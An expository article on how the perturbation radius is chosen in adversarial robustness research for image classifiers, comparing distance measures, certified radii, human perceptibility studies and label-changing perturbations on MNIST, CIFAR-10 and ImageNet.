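# How large is a small perturbation? Choosing the radius in adversarial robustness, Hamming distance on images, and Lipschitz bounds

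## What a robustness claim says and what the radius does in it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone changes its input slightly. Most research on it concerns neural networks that classify images. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing that a change to a picture, often too small to detect, can alter the label a network gives it. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show a network that correctly classifies a traffic sign as "go right or straight" but labels it "go left or straight" after a slight change to the image, of size 0.88.

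Whether a change of 0.88 is small depends on how we measure it, the scale of the pixel values, and what the network is for. A robustness claim specifies the distance measure, the pixel scale, and a perturbation radius ε. The claim is that the network gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of a given input.

### From pixels to a certified radius

An image reaches the network as a list of n numbers. A grey-scale picture has one number per pixel and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them all between 0 and 1. A classifier is then a function f that takes a point x in [0,1]ⁿ and returns a score fⱼ(x) for each class j. Its label is the class with the highest score:

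C(x) = argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x)

The lead of that score over the next highest is the margin, m. Given a distance d between images, the perturbation ball around x is the set of all images within the radius:

B(x, ε) = { x′ in [0,1]ⁿ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

An adversarial example is an image x′ in this ball that the network misclassifies although it classifies x correctly. Judging a label wrong requires a standard outside the network. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) include this standard in the definition as an oracle that determines the correct label, in practice usually the agreement of human labellers. On their definition, x′ is adversarial only if people give x and x′ the same label. Other definitions omit human judgement. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) requires only that x′ lie within the radius and receive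 a label other than the correct one for x, and mentions human observers as the intuition behind this. This definition is easier to compute with, but it assumes that every image within ε of x has the same correct label as x, which is false for some of those images if ε is too large.

Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples from the ball. With y for the correct label of x, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define it as

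C(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε)

One adversarial example refutes such a claim, but failing to find one does not prove it, because the ball contains far too many images to check individually. A small colour image might have 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can change by up to 8 in either direction, the ball contains 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits, ignoring the limits at 0 and 255.

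Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the claim holds:

RA(ε) = share of test pairs (x, y) with C(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x, ε)

Robust accuracy at ε = 0 is ordinary accuracy, and for a given network it cannot rise as ε grows. *SORA* (2026), which presents a fast training method of that name, reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, with a separate network trained for each radius. Accuracy under attack was 67% at a radius of 4/255, 49% at 8/255, 37% at 12/255 and 27% at 16/255. True robust accuracy may be lower, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. The ranking of methods also depends on the radius. Two rival methods in the same comparison, MultiGrad and N-FGSM, tie at 66% at 4/255, but at 16/255 N-FGSM reaches 29% and MultiGrad falls to zero.

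One can also drop the preset radius and ask how far a given network holds out around a given image. This is the maximum safe radius:

r(x) = the largest ε such that C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ in B(x, ε)

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe it as the distance from x to the network's decision boundary. (For a distance that counts changed pixels, it is one less than the smallest count that flips the label.) The formula compares C(x′) with the network's own label C(x), not with the correct label y. A network can therefore be very stable around an image it misclassifies, which is why robust accuracy has to check correctness separately.

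Finding r(x) exactly is hard. As Wu and colleagues point out, an adversarial example gives only an upper bound: the altered traffic sign proves that r(x) is no more than 0.88, and a closer failure may exist. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) cites a proof that the exact calculation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, the common units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. No known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore look for a certified radius, a radius within which they can prove that the label never changes:

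r_cert(x) ≤ r(x)

A sound method never certifies a radius larger than the true one, but it may be loose, certifying a radius much smaller than the true one. *LEVIS* (2024) compared the radius from an exact solver with a sound lower bound that takes little compute, using networks trained to solve a power-grid planning problem. The exact radius was between 2.2 and 9.9 times as large as the bound, depending on the distance used. Mistaking the bound for the true radius would make the networks seem far more fragile than they were.

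### How robust a network is and how robust it ought to be

The maximum safe radius is a property of a network and an image that people can estimate but not choose, whereas the radius ε in a robustness claim is a requirement that someone chose. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) measures the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example, and separately sets ε as the threshold below which adversarial examples should not exist. It then uses both to define adversarial frequency, the probability that the measured distance is at most ε. For a single input, the verification tool in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) decides whether the network is safe by comparing the radius it has verified with the radius required.

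Reporting only whether an image's safe radius reaches a preset ε discards information about the radius itself. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, estimated one network's maximum safe radius around each of 88 CIFAR-10 images, measuring distance as the largest change to any single value. The mean was 0.0298, or 7.6/255, just under the customary requirement of 8/255. The median was 0.0252, so more than half of the images fail at 8/255. They argue that researchers should report measured radii instead of robust accuracy at one preset ε, partly because they could find no rigorous justification for the usual values of ε.

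That is a good argument about measurement, but we still need a requirement, since a mean of 0.0298 is neither good nor bad until someone specifies how much robustness the task needs. The law does not set that level either. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no agreement among policymakers on how to define robustness, how to measure it, or what threshold is enough.

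Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, observe that, as far as they know, researchers have picked perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each dataset. They propose an algorithm that searches for the ε at which attacks cut the accuracy of an ordinary random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) by a tenth. This is sensible for comparing training methods, because every method then faces the same moderately hard test. It would be a poor safety standard, because a more fragile model would face a weaker requirement. On three of the four datasets they plot, deeper trees seemed to give a smaller ε.

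### Four distances on one image

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, split a robustness requirement into constraints on which inputs are admissible, on distance, and on what behaviour counts as failure. The radius is only one parameter of the distance constraint. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also treats the choice of distance as part of the specification, alongside the radius.

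Four distances cover most of the literature. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with entries δ₁ to δₙ.

- ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change: max |δᵢ|.
- ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).
- ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes: |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- Hamming distance, also written ℓ0, is the number of pixels at which x and x′ differ, whatever the size of each difference. A budget of changed pixels is written k.

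For colour images, the last definition must specify whether to count pixels or colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, so two 32 by 32 images are at most 1,024 apart. Counting colour values separately would raise the maximum to 3,072.

We can change one such image in two ways. The first change moves each of its 3,072 values up or down by 8/255, keeping them between 0 and 1. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes this ℓ∞ radius as common on benchmarks like CIFAR-10. The second change turns a single black pixel white, so three values go from 0 to 1.

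| Distance | Every value moves by 8/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| Hamming | 1,024 | 1 |

By ℓ2 distance the two changes are practically the same size: √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74 and √3 = 1.73. By Hamming distance the first is 1,024 times the second, but by ℓ∞ distance the second is larger. The first calculation is an instance of the general rule that the ℓ2 length of a change is at most √n times its ℓ∞ size. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses this rule to make ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks comparable. They are comparable only in a limited sense, because an ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 contains both altered images, while the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes the one with the white pixel.

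A radius is therefore meaningful only with a stated distance. A radius of 1 allows one changed pixel under Hamming distance. Under ℓ∞ distance it allows every image, because no pixel value can change by more than 1, so only a network that gives every image the same label could be robust at that radius. Measured radii also depend on the distance. For the same 88 images and network, Liang and colleagues found mean radii of 12.02 in ℓ1, 1.00 in ℓ2 and 0.0298 in ℓ∞.

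Gerlach and colleagues hold that the choice of distance has to fit the threat. Habit and convenience also influence the choice, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* gives practical reasons for the popularity of ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner considered none of the usual distances a perfect measure of what looks similar to people, and declined to say which was best.

A function's Lipschitz constant also depends on the choice of distance. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′). For the function 3x + 1 on ordinary numbers, L is 3, so moving x by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. If a class score has Lipschitz constant L, its value anywhere in the ball differs from its value at the center by at most L times the radius.

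### Grounds for choosing a radius

Whoever demands robustness at a radius ε should be able to defend that ε, and there are four grounds on which to do so.

**People cannot see the change.** If two images look identical, a network that labels them differently has mislabeled at least one. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a well-known network misclassify photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of at most 1/255. This argument is hard to dispute but covers few cases. It does not apply to a driving system, cited by Huang and colleagues, that steered the wrong way once experimenters added rain to the scene, because people can see rain.

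**The correct answer stays the same.** Under this criterion, the change may be visible as long as the oracle would not alter the label. One white pixel on a photograph of a dog is easy to spot, but the correct label is still "dog". The upper limit on the radius is the class-changing distance ε*, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the correct label. Requiring robustness beyond ε* is a mistake, because a network that met the requirement would have to mislabel some images.

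If every pair of images with different labels is more than 2ε apart, their perturbation balls cannot overlap, so some classifier can satisfy the requirement on all the images. One can check this on a dataset without asking anyone to look at a perturbed image. But because nobody judges the perturbed images, the check shows only that the requirement is consistent with the labelled images, not what the correct label is partway between them.

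**Real noise and attackers stay within the radius.** This justification bases the radius on how much a sensor distorts its readings or how much an attacker can alter in the application. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) warns that a guarantee for every input in the ball may suit some threat models but be too strong where nobody is attacking, since a failure on a very improbable input may be acceptable in practice. *Safe AI* (2022) suggests that engineers compute the resilience they need from the perception network as part of the argument that the complete system is safe.

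## Radii in common use and whether people can see them

The most common ℓ∞ radii in research on image classifiers are 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits; 8/255 for CIFAR-10; and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 values come from a 2017 paper that gave only a general reason for them. An earlier paper gave a more careful argument for different values.

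### Where the numbers come from

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) relates the radius to the precision of image files. An 8-bit image cannot record a difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier has no good reason to respond if every value changes by less than that, because the camera or the file would have discarded the change. On ImageNet, the paper uses a radius of 0.007, which is the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the pixel scale of GoogLeNet, the network under attack. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same step is 0.0039.

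Changes this small can matter because their effects add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. In a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a radius of 1/255 then moves the sum by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by ε in whichever direction increases the network's error J:

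x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

The precision argument supports a radius of at most about 1/255. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses 0.25 on MNIST, about 64 times as large, and justifies it differently. Each MNIST pixel is close to either black or white and roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope when values move within a band of width 0.5. The paper adds that "human observers can read such images without difficulty". This justification depends on the images staying legible, not on the change being invisible, since a change of a quarter of the full range is easy to see. For a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, the paper uses 0.1 and gives no reason.

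In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) chose ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They wanted a set of allowed changes that "captures perceptual similarity between images", called the ℓ∞ ball a natural choice, and left better notions of similarity to future work. They did not explain why they chose these particular radii. The paper became influential for its method of training a network on the worst images that an attack called projected gradient descent can find. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their MNIST network kept 89% accuracy at 0.3 and their CIFAR-10 network 46% at 8/255. Anyone who wanted to beat those figures had to use the same radii, which is probably how the radii became standard.

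ℓ∞ radii have a hard ceiling. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that. They made this point against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because the distortion is by then clearly perceptible. The grey image is enough to explain the failures above 0.5. Perceptibility is a weak explanation at 0.4, because a network can learn to ignore changes that people can see. The radius of 0.3 may simply have been the largest round number at which the method worked.

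At first, ImageNet had no single radius. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Kurakin and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method at radii from 2/255 to 32/255 and found error rates between 63% and 69%. The radius now in use, 4/255, is within that range, but neither Goodfellow and colleagues nor Mądry and colleagues proposed it.

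The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 does not come from Mądry and colleagues, who ran ℓ2 attacks only as an extra check on networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Their MNIST network still had quite good accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 4.5, where they thought the changes were large enough to confuse a person. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2.3/255 each, or all three values of a single pixel by about 74/255 each. For ℓ1 distance, Liang and colleagues describe a radius of 12 as typical, which is enough to change every value by about 1/255 or to turn four black pixels white.

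Liang and colleagues found no rigorous justification for the usual radii and suspect that the choices are purely empirical. The one stated reason they found comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, which requires that the correct label stay the same throughout the perturbation ball. They object that this would support other values equally well. They are right, because the requirement only sets an upper limit on the radius. If the correct label stays the same under every change of up to 8/255, it also stays the same under every change of up to 4/255, and may do so up to 12/255.

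### Testing whether people notice

Many papers call their perturbations imperceptible. We can test this claim by mixing altered and original images and asking people to tell them apart. If they do no better than guessing, the change is invisible under those conditions.

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online for such a test. Participants first saw a clean image and one altered at 8/255, then another clean image and one altered at 1/255, so they knew that some changes would be faint. Each person then judged whether 50 images of birds, each 224 by 224 pixels, had been altered. The images were ten photographs in five versions: clean, and altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People did poorly at 2/255 and almost always missed the changes at 1/255. They noticed most alterations at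 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that changes of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

Participants could detect changes more easily than they would in ordinary life, because they knew what to look for and saw the same bird in several versions. But a change that attentive people can see is not invisible, and a security claim should not depend on nobody paying attention. The study does not directly test 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. It is closer to ImageNet, where classifiers commonly receive photographs at 224 by 224. The standard radius for ImageNet is 4/255, and most participants noticed something at that radius.

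Other attacks at the same radius are harder to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order. They identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

These rates are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that people called altered. If it were 25%, overall accuracy at 8/255 would be (27.4 + 75) / 2 = 51%, close to chance. If it were 5%, overall accuracy would be 61%, and some people would be seeing a real difference. The paper notes that accuracy on clean images also fell when the radius dropped from 16/255 to 8/255, which suggests more guessing.

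A second experiment in the same paper held the radius at 16/255 and varied the attack. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. The radius alone therefore does not determine visibility, but because participants had to pick half of the images, the percentages only measure how visible the attacks were relative to each other.

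Asking people to rate the difference gives a less definite answer. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of images, with the original on the left and the altered image on the right. They gave 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw one that was not annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The average stayed below 2 for radii up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. Many people could have seen a difference even where the average was below 2, since it would be 1.5 if half of them gave 1 and half gave 2.

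### Perceptual distances

Human studies are slow, so researchers often compute a score that is supposed to track perception. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, describes the common scores. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and ranges from −1 to 1, where values near 1 mean the images are similar. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are, so lower values mean greater similarity. According to the survey, LPIPS matches human vision better than traditional measures do.

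Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, computed LPIPS and SSIM for a large set of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images. As the radius grew from 8/255 to 16/255 and 32/255, mean LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.24 and 0.40, and mean SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47. They decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255. They argue that a good score supports a claim of low measured distortion but does not show that people cannot see the change.

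*Unlearnable Faces* (2026) compares methods of altering face photographs so that networks cannot learn from them, and calls the results imperceptible at native resolution. Yet its scores at 8/255 are similar or worse, with LPIPS between 0.073 and 0.240 for the five methods that keep to this radius. The same kind of measurement is thus used to support opposite descriptions, and it cannot show whether people can see the changes until someone establishes an LPIPS value below which they see nothing.

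Direct evidence against such scores also comes from an experiment in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that people can detect. Distances in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ family, SSIM, and distances between network activations all failed to match people's judgements. The ℓ3 distance, which cubes the changes where ℓ2 squares them, came closest but still left considerable variation unexplained.

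Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that network activations measure perception. Adversarial examples exist because a network can assign very different activations to two images that look the same to us, and a distance built from activations may have the same flaw.

A perceptual distance also needs a radius. Liang and colleagues examined an attack that allows any image within an LPIPS distance of 0.5. They found an adversarial example at a much smaller distance for each of 85 ImageNet photographs, and concluded that 0.5 is too large to be a reasonable budget. It is too large to be informative about that network, because every image fails. Whether it is too large as a requirement depends on what people see in pictures at that distance, not on the network's failures.

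### Why visibility varies at a fixed radius

Noise is easier to see in smooth regions of an image than in textured ones. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that hides marks in images. When the method could change every pixel by up to 4/255, the changes were visible in flat regions such as sea or sky. When it used a model of human vision to put the changes into textured regions, they were very hard to notice, even though the largest change averaged 14.5/255, more than three times as large in ℓ∞ distance. LPIPS captured these masking effects less well than hand-built models from image compression and watermarking.

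Whether people can see a perturbation also depends on how the image is displayed. A screen that shows only whole grey levels cannot show a change smaller than one level, which is why the pose-estimation study tested nothing below 1/255. Enlarging an image spreads each pixel over more of the visual field, and viewing it from far away blends neighbouring pixels. A claim that a perturbation is invisible should therefore state the image size and viewing distance.

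It also needs a viewing time, since people miss things at a glance that they would notice in a careful comparison. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) specifies all of this. Fifty online participants had up to 10 seconds to say whether two images were completely identical. The images covered about 8 degrees of the visual field, assuming a typical monitor and viewing distance. For perturbations of size 1 in the study's units, accuracy was 51% against a chance level of 50%, which is good evidence that people can't see them under those conditions.

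Visibility also depends on the network under attack. A robust network is harder to fool, so the changes that fool it are more likely to be visible. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) disputes the common claim that attacks are imperceptible, and observes that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network.

### Visible changes can be harmless or dangerous

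Suppose we did find the exact radius at which people begin to notice. It would still be a poor limit for a robustness requirement. An MNIST digit altered by 0.25 looks obviously degraded, yet people read it correctly, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made a mistake. (Whether people keep their label at larger radii is a separate experiment.)

Attackers often don't need to hide the changes they make to physical objects. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, list printed glasses that fool face recognition and graffiti that fools traffic-sign classifiers. Anyone can see the graffiti, but it is common on signs and doesn't stop people from reading them.

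Redgrave and Czajka argue, by contrast, that changes at low radii are the greater risk, especially where human operators could spot an altered image and correct the error. This is reasonable for a radiologist who looks at each scan, but not for a camera whose images nobody looks at, because a visible attack then works as well as an invisible one.

Some changes that people barely notice also lie far outside the usual ball. Shifting a picture one pixel to the right can change a value by the full range wherever a black pixel had a white neighbour, so the ℓ∞ distance from the original can be 1, the largest possible. Wong and colleagues therefore use Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves and how far. Moving a tenth of an image's total brightness by one pixel cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A network that passes every test at 8/255 could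 still fail on such changes.

### What a single radius hides

Even if everyone accepted 8/255, robust accuracy at that one radius would not fully describe a network. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give an extreme case in which a classifier that withstands every change up to just below the preset radius on all test images scores 0%, the same as one that withstands no change at all.

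Less extreme differences can reverse a ranking. Redgrave and Czajka tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, both trained with perturbations of up to 8/255. One was trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other with Redgrave and Czajka's own method, SIP-AT, which leaves the most informative pixels unaltered during training. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy under attack, averaged over five training runs. The last two give the drop in accuracy from the row above, calculated from those averages. At radius 0, they give the share of test images misclassified without any attack.

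| Radius | Accuracy, Mądry method | Accuracy, SIP-AT | Newly lost, Mądry method | Newly lost, SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.85% | 86.07% | 16.15% | 13.93% |
| 1/255 | 80.07% | 81.26% | 3.78% | 4.81% |
| 2/255 | 75.96% | 75.73% | 4.11% | 5.53% |
| 4/255 | 66.31% | 63.04% | 9.65% | 12.69% |
| 8/255 | 45.52% | 36.50% | 20.79% | 26.54% |

SIP-AT is ahead at radii 0 and 1/255 and behind from 2/255 on. The gap at 2/255 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the crossing point is uncertain, but at 8/255 SIP-AT trails by nine percentage points. Which network looks better therefore depends on whether they are compared at 1/255 or 8/255.

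Liang and colleagues see the same kind of reversal in what researchers often call the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, in which training a network to resist attacks makes it worse on ordinary images. Ordinary accuracy is robust accuracy at radius 0. On this view, the trade-off is another change of rank, with one network more robust at radius 0 and the other at a larger radius.

Robustness can also drop sharply just above the training radius, as Mądry and colleagues found when they attacked their MNIST network at a range of radii. They had trained it at a radius of 0.3, and training had not penalized errors on larger perturbations. The drop cannot be predicted from accuracy at 0.3 alone, and a real attacker has no reason to stay within the radius the developers chose.

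The simplest remedy is to report accuracy at many radii and plot it as a curve. Each column of the table gives five points on such a curve. A reversal appears as two curves that cross, and a collapse appears as a steep drop.

The curve contains the same information as the distribution of safe radii across images. If r(x) is the maximum safe radius around a test image, then

RA(ε) = share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which r(x) ≥ ε

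The last two columns of the table therefore sort the images by safe radius. Under the Mądry method, about 21% of the images withstand attacks at 4/255 but not at 8/255, and about 46% withstand attacks at 8/255. Because these figures come from attacks, the true safe radii may be smaller.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, built such distributions using proofs instead of attacks. They took 12 MNIST networks and up to 100 training and 100 test images for each, leaving out any the network misclassified. For each image they ran a verifier, a program that either proves a radius safe or finds an adversarial example within it. They considered 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399. If the verifier proved 0.003 safe and found an adversarial example at 0.005, they recorded 0.003. They used a form of binary search, which reduced the work to about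 12 checks per image. In 61 of 2,301 cases, time limits or errors left a wider gap between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest known to be unsafe.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the results were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. Most images then have fairly small safe radii and a few have much larger ones, so the average radius overstates how safe the typical image is. Tests on about 100 images each could easily miss moderate departures from this shape, and most of the networks with adversarial training did not fit it. Assuming the shape would therefore not be a safe substitute for measuring the radii.

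Measuring the distribution is safer than assuming its shape, but Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable distributions for many CIFAR-10 networks. For larger models, the practical choice is therefore usually a curve based on attacks. Robust accuracy at a preset radius requires an expert to name an acceptable perturbation in advance, and that knowledge may not exist yet. With the whole distribution, an engineer can look up the result after learning which radius the application needs.

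### The case for a shared radius

Siedel and colleagues prefer measured distances but concede that robust accuracy is easy to compare when everyone uses the same attack and radius. A leaderboard with a fixed radius also prevents researchers from reporting only the radius where their method wins, as the developers of SIP-AT could have done with 1/255. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and ImageNet models at 4/255 in ℓ∞.

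This is a good reason to agree on radii in advance, but not to agree on only one per distance. A leaderboard could just as well fix the four radii that Redgrave and Czajka used. That would take up to four times as much computing, and authors still couldn't pick the radius that makes their method look best.

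## Perturbations that change the correct answer

Agreeing on radii in advance makes results comparable, but a correct network may still be unable to pass the test. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an MNIST image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its 784 pixels change. If the perturbation ball around the 3 contains that 5, a network that answers 3 throughout the ball gets the 5 wrong.

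### Errors on either side of the class-changing distance

Write O(x) for the label that the oracle gives to x, and O(x) = ⊥ if people see no recognisable class in it. In this notation, the class-changing distance of x is

ε*(x) = min { d(x, x′) : O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥ }

Turning a digit into uniform grey destroys its label without giving it a new one, so the grey image does not count.

Near x, a network can make two opposite mistakes. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the correct label has stayed the same. Tramèr and colleagues call the image that provokes this a sensitivity adversarial example, and it is the kind of adversarial example that most research is about. A network can also be too invariant, keeping its answer when the correct label has changed. An invariance adversarial example is an image x′ within the radius of a correctly classified x for which

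C(x′) = C(x), but O(x′) ≠ O(x) and O(x′) ≠ ⊥

The limit on distance is necessary because, without it, any 3 that the network misreads as an 8 would count as an invariance example for every 8 in the dataset.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns one label to every image. No perturbation can change its answer, so it has no sensitivity examples, but it misses every real change of class. Its robust accuracy is low only because it mislabels most of the original images. A network that labels the originals correctly and keeps the same label everywhere within the radius has perfect robust accuracy, even where the correct class changes.

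### Why one radius cannot prevent both errors

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance measure. They call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images with the same correct label as x are closer to x than any image with a different label:

d(x, x₁) < d(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

By the usual distances, a perturbation that changes the correct answer can be as small as one that people barely notice. In one example, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible. In a photograph used by Jacobsen and colleagues, removing a tennis ball takes a smaller ℓ2 change (23.2) than a nearly invisible alteration of the whole picture (24.3), though they concede that this case is ambiguous because the photograph also contains a strawberry.

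Suppose the distance is misaligned at x. Let x₂ be the nearest image of another class, at distance ε*(x), and let x₁ be an image with the same correct label as x that is at least as far away. If the radius is below ε*(x), x₁ is outside the ball and the network may misclassify it. If the radius is ε*(x) or more, x₂ is inside the ball, and a network that meets the requirement must give it the label of x, which is wrong.

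With the smaller radius, the network can still classify x₁ correctly, whereas with the larger one it is certain to misclassify x₂. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to radii that are too large than to radii that are too small. It is unclear how much a small radius protects against changes beyond it, and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether networks that resist small changes also resist large changes that preserve the label.

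An aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance for digits, we could pick one example of each of the ten digits and give any new image the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example has the correct label, so this method would never make a mistake. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between images with different labels.

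The lemma is correct, but alignment is a very demanding standard. It requires a 3 in any position, size or handwriting to be closer to x than every image of another digit. A robustness requirement needs only that no image in the ball has a different correct label, which holds even for a crude distance like ℓ∞ if the radius is small enough. We need experiments to find out how small that is.

### How people relabelled altered digits

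Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust at large radii. They took 100 random test digits and looked for small changes that would turn each into a different digit. Searching every possible change is infeasible, so they borrowed strokes from real digits.

For Hamming distance, the attack on an 8 would work as follows:

1. Take the training images of all other digits and make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, shearing it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These changes should not alter which digit people see.
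2. Choose the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. It might be a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the range from black to white, and group these pixels into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and use a network trained to generate digits to judge which result looks most like a real digit of the new class.

The refinements after the second step halved the number of changed pixels on average, because the 8 does not have to match every stroke of the borrowed 3. The simpler ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel of the original as far towards the borrowed digit as the radius allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

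Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of evaluators chose the same new digit.

| Allowed change | Method | Digits that got a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming, 25.9 pixels on average for the successes | Algorithm | 55% |
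| ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The figures of 55% and 21% are probably too high for the 70% rule. For the Hamming attack, the paper reports 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old label and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 although there were only 100 digits. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, and 14 instead of 21 for the ℓ∞ attack. Their table still lists 55% and 21%, so those figures may count every digit whose most popular label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it.

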